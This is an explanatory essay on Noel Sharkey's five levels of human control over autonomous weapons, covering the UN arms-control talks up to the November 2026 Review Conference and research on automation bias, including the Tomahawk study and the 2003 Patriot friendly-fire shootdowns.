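# Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control over weapons and the case for deliberating on every target

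## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and Sharkey's campaign

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its crew watches a video feed and fires the missile, however far away the crew is. The popular name for autonomous weapons is "killer robots". Foulkes (2026), in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, uses it for weapons that select and kill without human intervention. That is nearly the same definition, but many autonomous weapons target radars, vehicles or incoming missiles rather than people.

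States have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the debate concerns how much control a person should keep. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, sorts human control into five levels, ranging from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that attacks with no person involved. He considers control adequate only when a person deliberates about each specific target.

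Sharkey started from the engineering concept of supervisory control, in which a person controls a machine through a computer program. Instead of controlling the aircraft directly with the stick, a pilot exercising supervisory control enters an altitude into the autopilot, watches the instruments and takes over if something looks wrong. Most modern weapons have a computer somewhere between the operator and the warhead, so what the person still does matters more than whether a computer is involved.

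### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules come up often in the debate over autonomous weapons.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. They may attack a lorry carrying shells to the front, for example, but not the same model carrying flour to a village.

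Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who flattens an occupied apartment block to kill one lookout on the roof breaks this rule, even though the lookout is a combatant.

Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing the method and time of attack, and calling it off if the situation changes. If an air force can destroy a bridge with the same military effect at night or at noon on market day, it must attack at night.

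All three rules depend on the facts of a particular place and time, and proportionality also requires someone to weigh lives against military gain, which have no common unit. Supporters of a ban have concentrated on the first rule. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, they doubt that weapons operating without human control can tell armed combatants from unarmed civilians. That doubt is partly about the state of the technology, so better sensors and software could weaken it. Sharkey also argues from the psychology of the people in charge, and better sensors do not weaken that argument.

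### In the loop, on the loop, off the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe human control using the control engineering idea of a loop, in which a system senses, decides, acts and then senses again. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until the person acts. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, as when a ship's defensive gun fires automatically at incoming missiles. With people off the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after it is activated.

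Sharkey found "a human in the loop" too vague to be of much use. It could mean a person who presses a button when the computer marks a target, having seen only the mark, or one who programs the mission in advance and is not watching when the weapon strikes. A government could use either arrangement and still keep a promise to have a human in the loop, even though nobody had looked at the target and thought about it.

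Campaigners have preferred to speak of "meaningful human control", by which they mean more than having a person "in the loop" who only presses a button. People who use the phrase disagree about what else meaningful control requires. Sharkey tried to define it with five levels that describe what the person does before an attack.

### From newspaper warnings to UN working papers

Sharkey was born in Belfast in 1948 and is now an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics. British television viewers know him as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a contest in which home-built robots fight. He has a doctorate in psychology and held posts in psychology at Stanford and in computer science at Yale, which partly explains why he worries about the operator as much as the machine.

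Sharkey began writing about military robots around 2006, and the *Guardian* published his article "Robot wars are a reality" in August 2007. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the bioethicist Rob Sparrow, as *New Scientist* reported that month. ICRAC's original mission statement called on states only to start discussing arms control for military robots, which no government forum was doing at the time.

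In 2013 ICRAC helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the time of its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the coalition had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries. It wants a binding treaty that rejects the automation of killing and guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force.

In March 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a meeting of experts at which Sharkey spoke about supervisory control. That spring, states opened their own talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In July, ICRAC declared that it had fulfilled its founding mission because the discussion it had called for was under way, and its members wrote a new mission statement.

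Sharkey set out the levels in an open paper in 2014 and returned to them in "Staying in the loop", a chapter in a 2016 academic volume on autonomous weapons. In April 2018, as chair of ICRAC, he wrote a working paper for the CCW's expert group, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Delegates had expressed interest in meaningful human control since 2014, and Sharkey pointed them to the large scientific and engineering literature on how people supervise machines. He returned to Geneva that August to deliver ICRAC's general statement.

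Sharkey has since stepped back and is now emeritus chair of ICRAC, which Asaro chairs. In May 2025, when the UN General Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, Asaro and Matthew Breay Bolton, a disarmament scholar, spoke for the group. ICRAC lists no 2025 statements by Sharkey, though its list ends that May. The group's emphasis has also widened. In ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro told delegates that autonomous weapons threaten global stability and would probably cause more civilian harm, and he criticised private technology companies for speeding up their production. A person could accept all of these points without accepting Sharkey's claim about deliberation.

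### Twelve years of talks

Parties to the CCW add rules on particular weapons by adopting protocols, and there are now five. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a decision.

States split early over whether to ban autonomous weapons. Austria and New Zealand were among those that wanted a total ban, as the Arms Control Association reported, while Russia and the United States, which were both developing such weapons, rejected a binding agreement and offered a code of conduct. At the Review Conference of December 2021, states agreed only to continue talks, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition, and campaigners began to ask publicly whether they needed a separate process outside the CCW.

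In 2023 the parties gave their expert group a new three-year mandate. Its chair kept a "rolling text", a draft revised as the sessions went on, that included provisions on human control. During 2025, discussion also spread from Geneva to New York (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

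Outside pressure grew as the mandate neared its end. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric asked for bans and restrictions by 2026. In August 2026, with no treaty close to agreement, they repeated the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down.

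### Who wanted a treaty, and why

About 100 states went into the Review Conference of November 2026 wanting binding rules. At the midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to finish a treaty within a year, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting.

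Opponents of autonomous weapons told Al Arabiya in 2021 that the weapons endanger civilians, blur accountability and make escalation more likely. By 2026 the issue had also become urgent because, as Brazil's delegate pointed out, armies were already using them. The ICRC accepts that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons but thinks the existing rules leave questions unanswered. It would prohibit the most unacceptable weapons without banning all of them. It also argues that clear rules would save developers from costly redesigns and legal risk.

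The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some of the military powers said that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany also resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The summary also lists "European and NATO states", along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or willing to consider one, so it is hard to tell from it which European states held which position.

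Russia has been frank about its lack of interest. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who, at a UN debate in May 2023, acknowledged that human control was the priority for many delegations but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Other governments' worry is easier to sympathise with. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which a state that restrains its own forces may give an advantage to a less careful enemy. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports this in connection with a separate declaration on military AI, but the worry applies at least as strongly to a binding treaty.

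Existing law already prohibits using a weapon among civilians if it cannot tell them from soldiers, and a new treaty would add nothing to that prohibition. But none of the three rules specifies how much a person must know about a target, or how long that person must think, before a machine attacks it. Sharkey wants a rule that specifies both, but states that consider the present law complete have little reason to want one.

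### The November 2026 Review Conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who writes from the pro-treaty side, tracked the wording. By Thursday evening, the operative parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that is not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had been proposed in place of "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, and nobody seemed sure what it was. The majority then weakened its demand in steps, from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

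At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. In the *Guardian*'s account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, diplomats accused Russia, one of the two main opponents, of deliberate filibustering, but described the other, the United States, as looking for a text that everyone could accept. The United States still had its own terms, including a proposal to spend five years settling a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bans, replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

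On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and one of ICRAC's vice-chairs, called the agreement a "damp squib". The Swiss have a point, because the parties now have a drafting task and a deadline, which they lacked after 2021. But the consensus rule still applies to the drafting, so Russia or the United States can veto any binding text, including any requirement that a person deliberate before an attack.

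## The five levels and what counts as deliberation

Sharkey numbers his levels from the most human control to the least. The table lays out the version he has used since March 2014.

| Level | Who picks the target | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | Deliberate about the target, then start the attack | No attack |
| 2 | The person, from a program's list | Choose which target to attack | No attack |
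| 3 | The program | Approve the target | No attack |
| 4 | The program | Veto within a limited time to stop the attack | The attack goes ahead |
| 5 | The program | Nothing | The attack goes ahead |

An operator who falls asleep at Level 3 prevents an attack. At Level 4 the same nap lets the attack go ahead.

### Ten levels of automation, cut to five

Sharkey says in his 2018 paper, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, that he adapted the levels from research on supervisory control. Engineers in that field have long used a ten-level scale of automation, which grew out of work on underwater robots in the 1970s. Cummings (2014) describes the scale in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and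 at level 6 it allows "a restricted time to veto" before going ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells anyone afterwards.

Sharkey does not name this scale in his open papers. But his Level 4 contains the same phrase about a restricted time to veto, and his Levels 2 and 3 match other steps, so he probably worked from it or something similar. He combined the top four steps into a single Level 5, which makes sense for weapons because a report from the computer after launch does not help the people the missile hits.

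Sharkey also changed the other end of the scale. As Cummings points out, the engineers' scale is mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision. An officer can have all the authority and still shoot on a hunch, but Sharkey's Level 1 requires the person to deliberate. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, February 2014) described a person who "engages with and selects a target" in its definition, and called for deliberation only in the explanation underneath. (Maya Brehm was a consultant to Article 36, the British group that brought "meaningful human control" into the debate.) A month later, Sharkey had moved deliberation into the definition.

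Sharkey's levels grade what the person does, not how autonomous the machine is. In his summary of a talk he gave at the Red Cross meeting of March 2014, published in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he wrote that this approach makes clear the person's role, the chain of command and who is accountable. The summary of his 2016 chapter, *Staying in the loop*, makes the same case. Grading the person's role is also practical. A crew might switch the same launcher from Level 3 to Level 4 by changing one setting, so an inspector would learn very little from a label on the launcher. After a bad strike, investigators could ask what the operator had to do and whether the operator did it.

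A person can still use computers under these requirements, and Sharkey wants each to do the work they do well. In the same summary, he says that computers are good at searching large data sets, sorting and responding quickly, and that people are good at deliberating, applying experience to new situations and thinking about their own reasons.

### Rakes or rifles

Sharkey gives the example of people loading muckrakes onto a truck. An observer who judges at a glance may decide they are loading rifles. Sharkey uses the scene to illustrate one kind of mistake, but it also helps show how the levels differ. Suppose a drone circling over a farmyard at dusk films four people lifting long, thin objects onto a truck.

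At Level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal, the operator has only the video and has to work out what the objects are. She can zoom in, ask troops nearby who farms there, and wait to see where the truck goes. If she concludes that the objects are rifles, she still has to consider whether destroying the truck is worth the danger to the family in the house next door. She can also call off the attack if a child climbs into the cab.

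At Level 2, a program offers the operator three possible targets: the truck, a shed and a van behind the barn. She may choose one or none. Sharkey thinks this could be acceptable if she really deliberates. According to Sharkey and Brehm, she must be able to judge whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, whether any of the suggestions is a lawful target, and which would cause the least civilian harm. If she considers only which target is most valuable, she may still destroy a truck that is carrying only rakes.

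At Level 3 the program draws a box around the truck, labels it a weapons transport and prompts her to approve the target. She can refuse, but she now starts from the program's answer, and people tend to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, and it is why Sharkey calls Level 3 unacceptable in the 2018 paper.

At Level 4, the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes the attack within a short time, say fifteen seconds. Sharkey rejects this because the time limit strengthens automation bias and leaves no room for doubt. He also objects that the law of war requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian when they are unsure. At Level 4, an operator who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect agreed to the attack.

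At Level 5, nobody is watching the farmyard. Someone set the drone that morning to attack trucks carrying weapons, and its software matches this truck to that description. Nobody has the chance to consider whether the truck is carrying rakes instead. Sharkey rejects Level 5 because the weapon both selects the target and applies the force.

### The five conditions

Sharkey ends the 2018 paper with five conditions that he considers necessary for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

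1. be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack is likely to do, including by accident;
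5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

Sharkey and Brehm had listed nearly the same requirements in February 2014 under the name "engaged human control". They applied these requirements to Level 1 and said Level 2 might be acceptable if it also met them.

None of the five conditions depends on who found the target, so Level 2 can pass. A person who gets a list from a program and thinks hard about each entry has deliberated. Sharkey's test is deliberation, which only Level 1 includes by definition. The scheme has a small gap, because it doesn't cover a soldier who picks a target without a computer and fires on impulse. He has not deliberated, so he is not at Level 1, and the other four levels all involve a program.

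Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can test an abort switch and look up how many seconds an operator had, but would find it far harder to establish that the operator took an active mental part, since someone can stare at a screen for ten minutes while thinking about something else.

### Sharkey's changing verdict on Level 3

In February 2014, Sharkey and Brehm called Level 3 unacceptable because experiments had shown that it creates automation bias. In his summary for the Red Cross meeting in March, Sharkey wrote that Level 3 "could be acceptable" with adequate time for deliberation, and rejected only Levels 4 and 5. By April 2018 he was again calling Level 3 unacceptable, with no exception for extra time. He repeated this position in his chapter of a guide for campaigners published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020).

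He does not explain these changes in the open papers. New evidence is an unlikely reason, because the experiment he cites in 2018 dates from 2006, and he and Brehm were already relying on similar findings in February 2014. He may have softened his position in March because his audience included officials from 21 states, but this explains little, since the 2018 paper was also for government delegates.

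The two verdicts imply different views of what the levels are for. If Level 3 is acceptable when the person has enough time, then the level number is only a first guess about whether she is deliberating, and the five conditions determine whether she is. If Level 3 is unacceptable however long she has, then a single suggestion with an approve button must itself impair her judgement.

The first view fits better with the rest of what Sharkey says. He allows Level 2 if there is proof of deliberation, and a Level 2 list with only one target is hard to distinguish from a Level 3 request for approval. It would be odd if adding a second target to the list made an unacceptable weapon acceptable.

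The stricter verdict still has some merit as a treaty rule, because inspectors can check whether a weapon has an approve button but not whether its operator deliberates. If most operators with such a button come to trust the computer, banning the button might protect more civilians than asking every army to promise that its operators deliberate. But that would be a precaution based on how people usually behave, and it would not show that nobody can deliberate at Level 3.

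In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots guide, Sharkey tells readers not to treat the levels as definitive or absolute. He calls them "thought tools" for working out whether a new method of control is good enough, and a method may fall between two levels or need a new one. This is sensible advice, but it means that a government cannot show that a weapon is acceptable by announcing that it runs at Level 2. The government has to show what the operator sees, how long the operator has and what else the operator is doing at the time.

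### Hard cases

Suppose the program in the farmyard ranks its three targets, with the truck at the top. This is still Level 2, but Sharkey considers ranked lists "particularly problematic", because operators may take the first entry unless they have the time and attention to think. An operator who always takes the first entry is approving the program's choice, just as at Level 3. Programmers could remove this nudge by shuffling the list and hiding the scores, but a careful operator might want to know that the program gave the truck a very high confidence score and the shed a low one.

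If the Level 3 operator has an hour, a live picture of the farmyard and a radio link to troops nearby, she can meet all five conditions. Sharkey's verdict of March 2014 would allow this, but his verdict of 2018 would not. The hour removes the time pressure, but she still has the program's suggestion in front of her, so a lot depends on how she uses the time. If she spends it looking for signs that the objects are rakes, she is deliberating as well as anyone at Level 1. If forty requests arrive in that hour, she has ninety seconds for each. Both situations are Level 3 and only the conditions distinguish them, which is a good reason to rely on the conditions.

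Swarms raise the same problem of time on a larger scale. In the guide for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Sharkey grants that one or two people operating a swarm is a form of human control, but asks whether it lets them assess the targets. If an operator needs five minutes to deliberate about a target, she can consider twelve an hour, whether she has one drone or fifty. The drones can search and avoid each other automatically without weakening her control over the attacks. But if all fifty find something at once, either most of them wait or she approves the targets in a batch. An order to attack every armoured vehicle in the valley specifies only a target class, a kind of object described in advance. Each drone would then select its own vehicle, which is Level 5.

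In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treat swarming as a compelling reason for more human control because it can make a weapon's behaviour less predictable. But more human control would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm, which is to let a few people carry out many attacks.

The levels fit worst when a person only seems to be at Level 1. Imagine a commander who has all afternoon to decide, chooses a truck herself and orders the strike. She chose it because a program had sifted months of phone records and video and listed the driver as an arms smuggler. Sharkey's levels start when someone or something picks a target, so the program's earlier influence on her choice does not change the level.

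His first condition is more useful here. A commander who knows only the program's conclusion about the driver is not fully aware of the context, however long she thinks about it. If she can look at the recordings and have an analyst check them, the program has only helped with the research. If she has only the word "smuggler", her control is much closer to Level 3 than it appears. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require designers to give operators understandable information about how the machine processed its data and why it suggests a course of action. That would help, but an explanation from the program is not independent evidence that the program is right.

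### The exception for missile defences

Sharkey tolerates some weapons that fire without anyone deliberating. Systems such as Phalanx, C-RAM, Mantis and Iron Dome automatically shoot at incoming missiles, shells or mortar rounds. These systems are at Level 4 at best because, as Sharkey and Brehm noted, they detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so their operators can do little more than switch them on and off.

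Yet in a footnote to his March 2014 summary, Sharkey wrote that fixed defences of this type may be acceptable against military objects. He did not count them as fully autonomous, because they repeat a small set of programmed actions. He described them as working from a fixed base in predictable, uncluttered surroundings, with very low risk to civilians and people watching constantly, ready to shut them down. He also warned against expanding their role.

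This exception does not follow from the levels, since nobody deliberates about each shell. It depends on what the weapon shoots at and where. A mortar round in flight is not a person and is undoubtedly a lawful target. So Sharkey's full position is that a person must deliberate about every target except where a mistake is very unlikely to hurt a civilian. Amoroso and Tamburrini would go further and write exceptions for particular weapons and uses into a treaty.

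The safeguards in the footnote are weaker than they look. They include constant watching, but Cummings reports that people find it very difficult to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. The targets are not always unmanned either, since they include military aircraft, which usually have crews. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, notes that automated defences like Phalanx have mostly faced missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are largely absent.

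Sharkey illustrates the danger of giving people little time to veto an attack with the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile. During the Iraq war, Patriots hit two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. (He gives the year as 2004, but it was 2003.) The Patriot is not among the systems he lists as tolerable, but like them it intercepts incoming missiles, so an exception for missile defences is safe only where friendly and civilian aircraft are unlikely to fly into range.

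## The psychology behind the levels

Sharkey rejects Levels 3 and 4 because of how he expects people to think once a computer has suggested an answer. He takes his psychology from Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* divides reasoning into System 1 and System 2. Sharkey calls these automatic and deliberative reasoning.

Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and people are not aware of doing it. It lets them ride a bicycle or return a tennis serve. Deliberative reasoning is slow and takes effort, as when a diplomat works out how to answer an ultimatum. It uses attention and memory, so stress or a deadline can easily disrupt it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it only if they have attention to spare. An operator who glances at a screen and presses "approve" may believe she has deliberated about the target when her response was automatic.

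### What fast thinking gets wrong

Sharkey describes four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that matter in choosing targets. One is that it suppresses doubt, so a person given ambiguous information reaches one definite answer without thinking of alternatives. Another is that it invents causes and intentions by joining scraps of information into a story, which is how the muckrakes were mistaken for rifles.

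People relying on automatic reasoning also tend to accept a suggestion and then notice whatever supports it. Finally, automatic reasoning ignores missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, an operator might take a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter. A quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats, but the operator doesn't notice that anything is missing because the scene makes sense without the wolf.

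More time to think would not be enough to save this man, because an operator could study a tightly cropped video for an hour and still not see the wolf. Deliberation helps only if it prompts her to ask what is outside the frame and she can move the camera.

Sharkey presents the two kinds of reasoning as well established, but some psychologists doubt that reasoning divides cleanly into two kinds. Speed, lack of effort and lack of awareness do not always go together. An expert's quick judgement can be excellent, and people can reason slowly and carefully towards what they already wanted to believe. Sharkey's argument depends only on the claim that people miss more mistakes when they are hurried, distracted or looking at a ready-made answer, and experimenters can test that without settling how many systems the mind has.

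### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give examples of both kinds of error from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although their instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake. A pilot would make an omission error by failing to correct a drift in altitude shown on the altimeter because the autopilot gave no alert. In targeting, an operator might approve an attack on a truck that the software had wrongly labelled, or overlook the school next door because the software had not marked it.

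An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the machine was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude errors by people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. By that standard, a Level 4 operator who has too little time to examine a target may not be biased. Sharkey could still object that Level 4 gives her an impossible task, without appealing to psychology.

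They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Extra time should help with the weak form, but it may do little for an operator who has already seen the rakes and still trusts the label "rifles". Sharkey has changed his mind about whether enough time makes Level 3 acceptable, and the answer depends partly on which form is more common.

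### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main experimental evidence against Level 3 is a study of an interface for controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles by Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT. He reports that operators using Level 3 control were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He cites Cummings (2006), *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which discusses automation bias but does not describe the experiment. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, appears to describe the same study.

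The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk that a controller could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, such as a launcher that had just started transmitting, the controller would have to choose which missile to send. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether a computer should recommend a missile to the controller.

The study tested 64 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, after excluding six others who did badly on a quiz. The students had about an hour and a half of training. They worked from a paper table with missiles listed down the side and targets across the top, which showed how long they had to redirect each suitable missile. Each student did the task twice, once with the plain table and once with shaded circles that ranked three candidate missiles from worst to best. They circled their choice while a classmate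 timed them with a stopwatch. Half the students also had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations (p < .001), and just as fast when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Having recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = .222). But students with recommendations gave significantly more wrong answers when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.)

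This is weak support for rejecting Level 3 outright. The students chose from a ranked list, which makes the test closer to Sharkey's Level 2 than to Level 3, where a person approves a single suggestion. They also chose a missile, not a target, so they didn't have to judge whether an attack was lawful. The students with wrong advice had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may have made their task harder regardless of the recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain say that the accuracy result does not establish cause and effect, though they think it suggests a bias.

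The Tomahawk researchers moved closer to Sharkey's view in their next prototype. The computer worked out which missiles could reach the target but made no recommendations, so the person chose from an unranked list. The researchers also cite a cleaner comparison by Sarter and Schroeder, who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that an aid should show information rather than recommend an action unless it is perfectly reliable. Their study is better evidence against an approve button than the Tomahawk study, but it doesn't show that nobody can use one well.

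### How the Patriots shot down friendly aircraft

Sharkey's example against Level 4 is the two Patriot shootings in 2003. He gives the wrong date for them, probably because he took it from Cummings, who makes the same mistake while citing an Army report from 2003. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how the shootings happened.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it (Level 3). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it (Level 4), and Cummings says the operator has ten seconds to do so. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootings, so Sharkey is right to link them to Level 4.

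The Tornado shootdown fits Sharkey's account well. The system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had learned from their training and commanders to trust the system, and they let the engagement go ahead.

After the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so his order amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor was launched at a missile that did not exist and hit the F/A-18. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, so he did not realise that he was deciding anything. That is a different error from accepting a suggestion too quickly.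 More time to veto might have saved the aircraft, but a clearer display might have saved it too.

Hawley puts much of the blame on training and boredom. An Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automated one. In Sharkey's terms, a weapon whose manual describes Level 4 control would operate at Level 5.

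The Army used automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to approve each shot. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) credit it with successful interceptions in both Gulf wars but call the number of friendly aircraft hit unacceptable. Although two accidents can show how Level 4 goes wrong, we can't tell from them how much safer the same crews would have been in semi-automatic mode.

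### Newer experiments

The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they didn't know it was random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

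When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. They were initially right in 72.1% of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, not much better than chance. They reversed despite a reminder that mistakes could kill children and the robot's warning that it was fallible.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real military targeting, and participants could check the robot only against a fading memory. They did have time to think, since the image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted before their first answer. But time to deliberate helps little without evidence to consider, which is a good reason for Sharkey to require awareness of the target area as well.

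Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% among those who knew most.

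Switching could be reasonable, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, so many were close to guessing and had good reason to want help.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined whether soldiers do better. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials counted and the public in 9%, with trials where the AI gave correct advice included in the totals. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

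In both aircraft experiments and in Holbrook's, people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. At Level 3 the operator sees the program's answer first, so the bias there could well be worse. A simple safeguard might be to hide the program's label until the operator has recorded her own judgement.

### Training helps, and people also ignore good advice

The cadets' results complicate the case for a flat ban on Level 3, because they suggest that the right people can learn to resist bad advice. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive training, so they cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, though the gap in resisting bad advice remained after adjusting for this.

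Evidence from other fields is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice, but in another study experienced pilots made more omission errors than novices. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. Cummings reports that participants in a flight simulation who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. An army could require such justification without changing its weapons.

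People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. In the 2025 field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received a robot's advice on a military ethical dilemma often doubted that a computer could understand morality. Such doubts might make operators defer less to a machine on civilian harm than on whether an object is a rifle, though what people write about trusting machines is a poor guide to what they do under pressure.

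Rejecting a correct identification can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it. Cummings blames a confusing display that did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. On either account, the people in the loop made the wrong decision.

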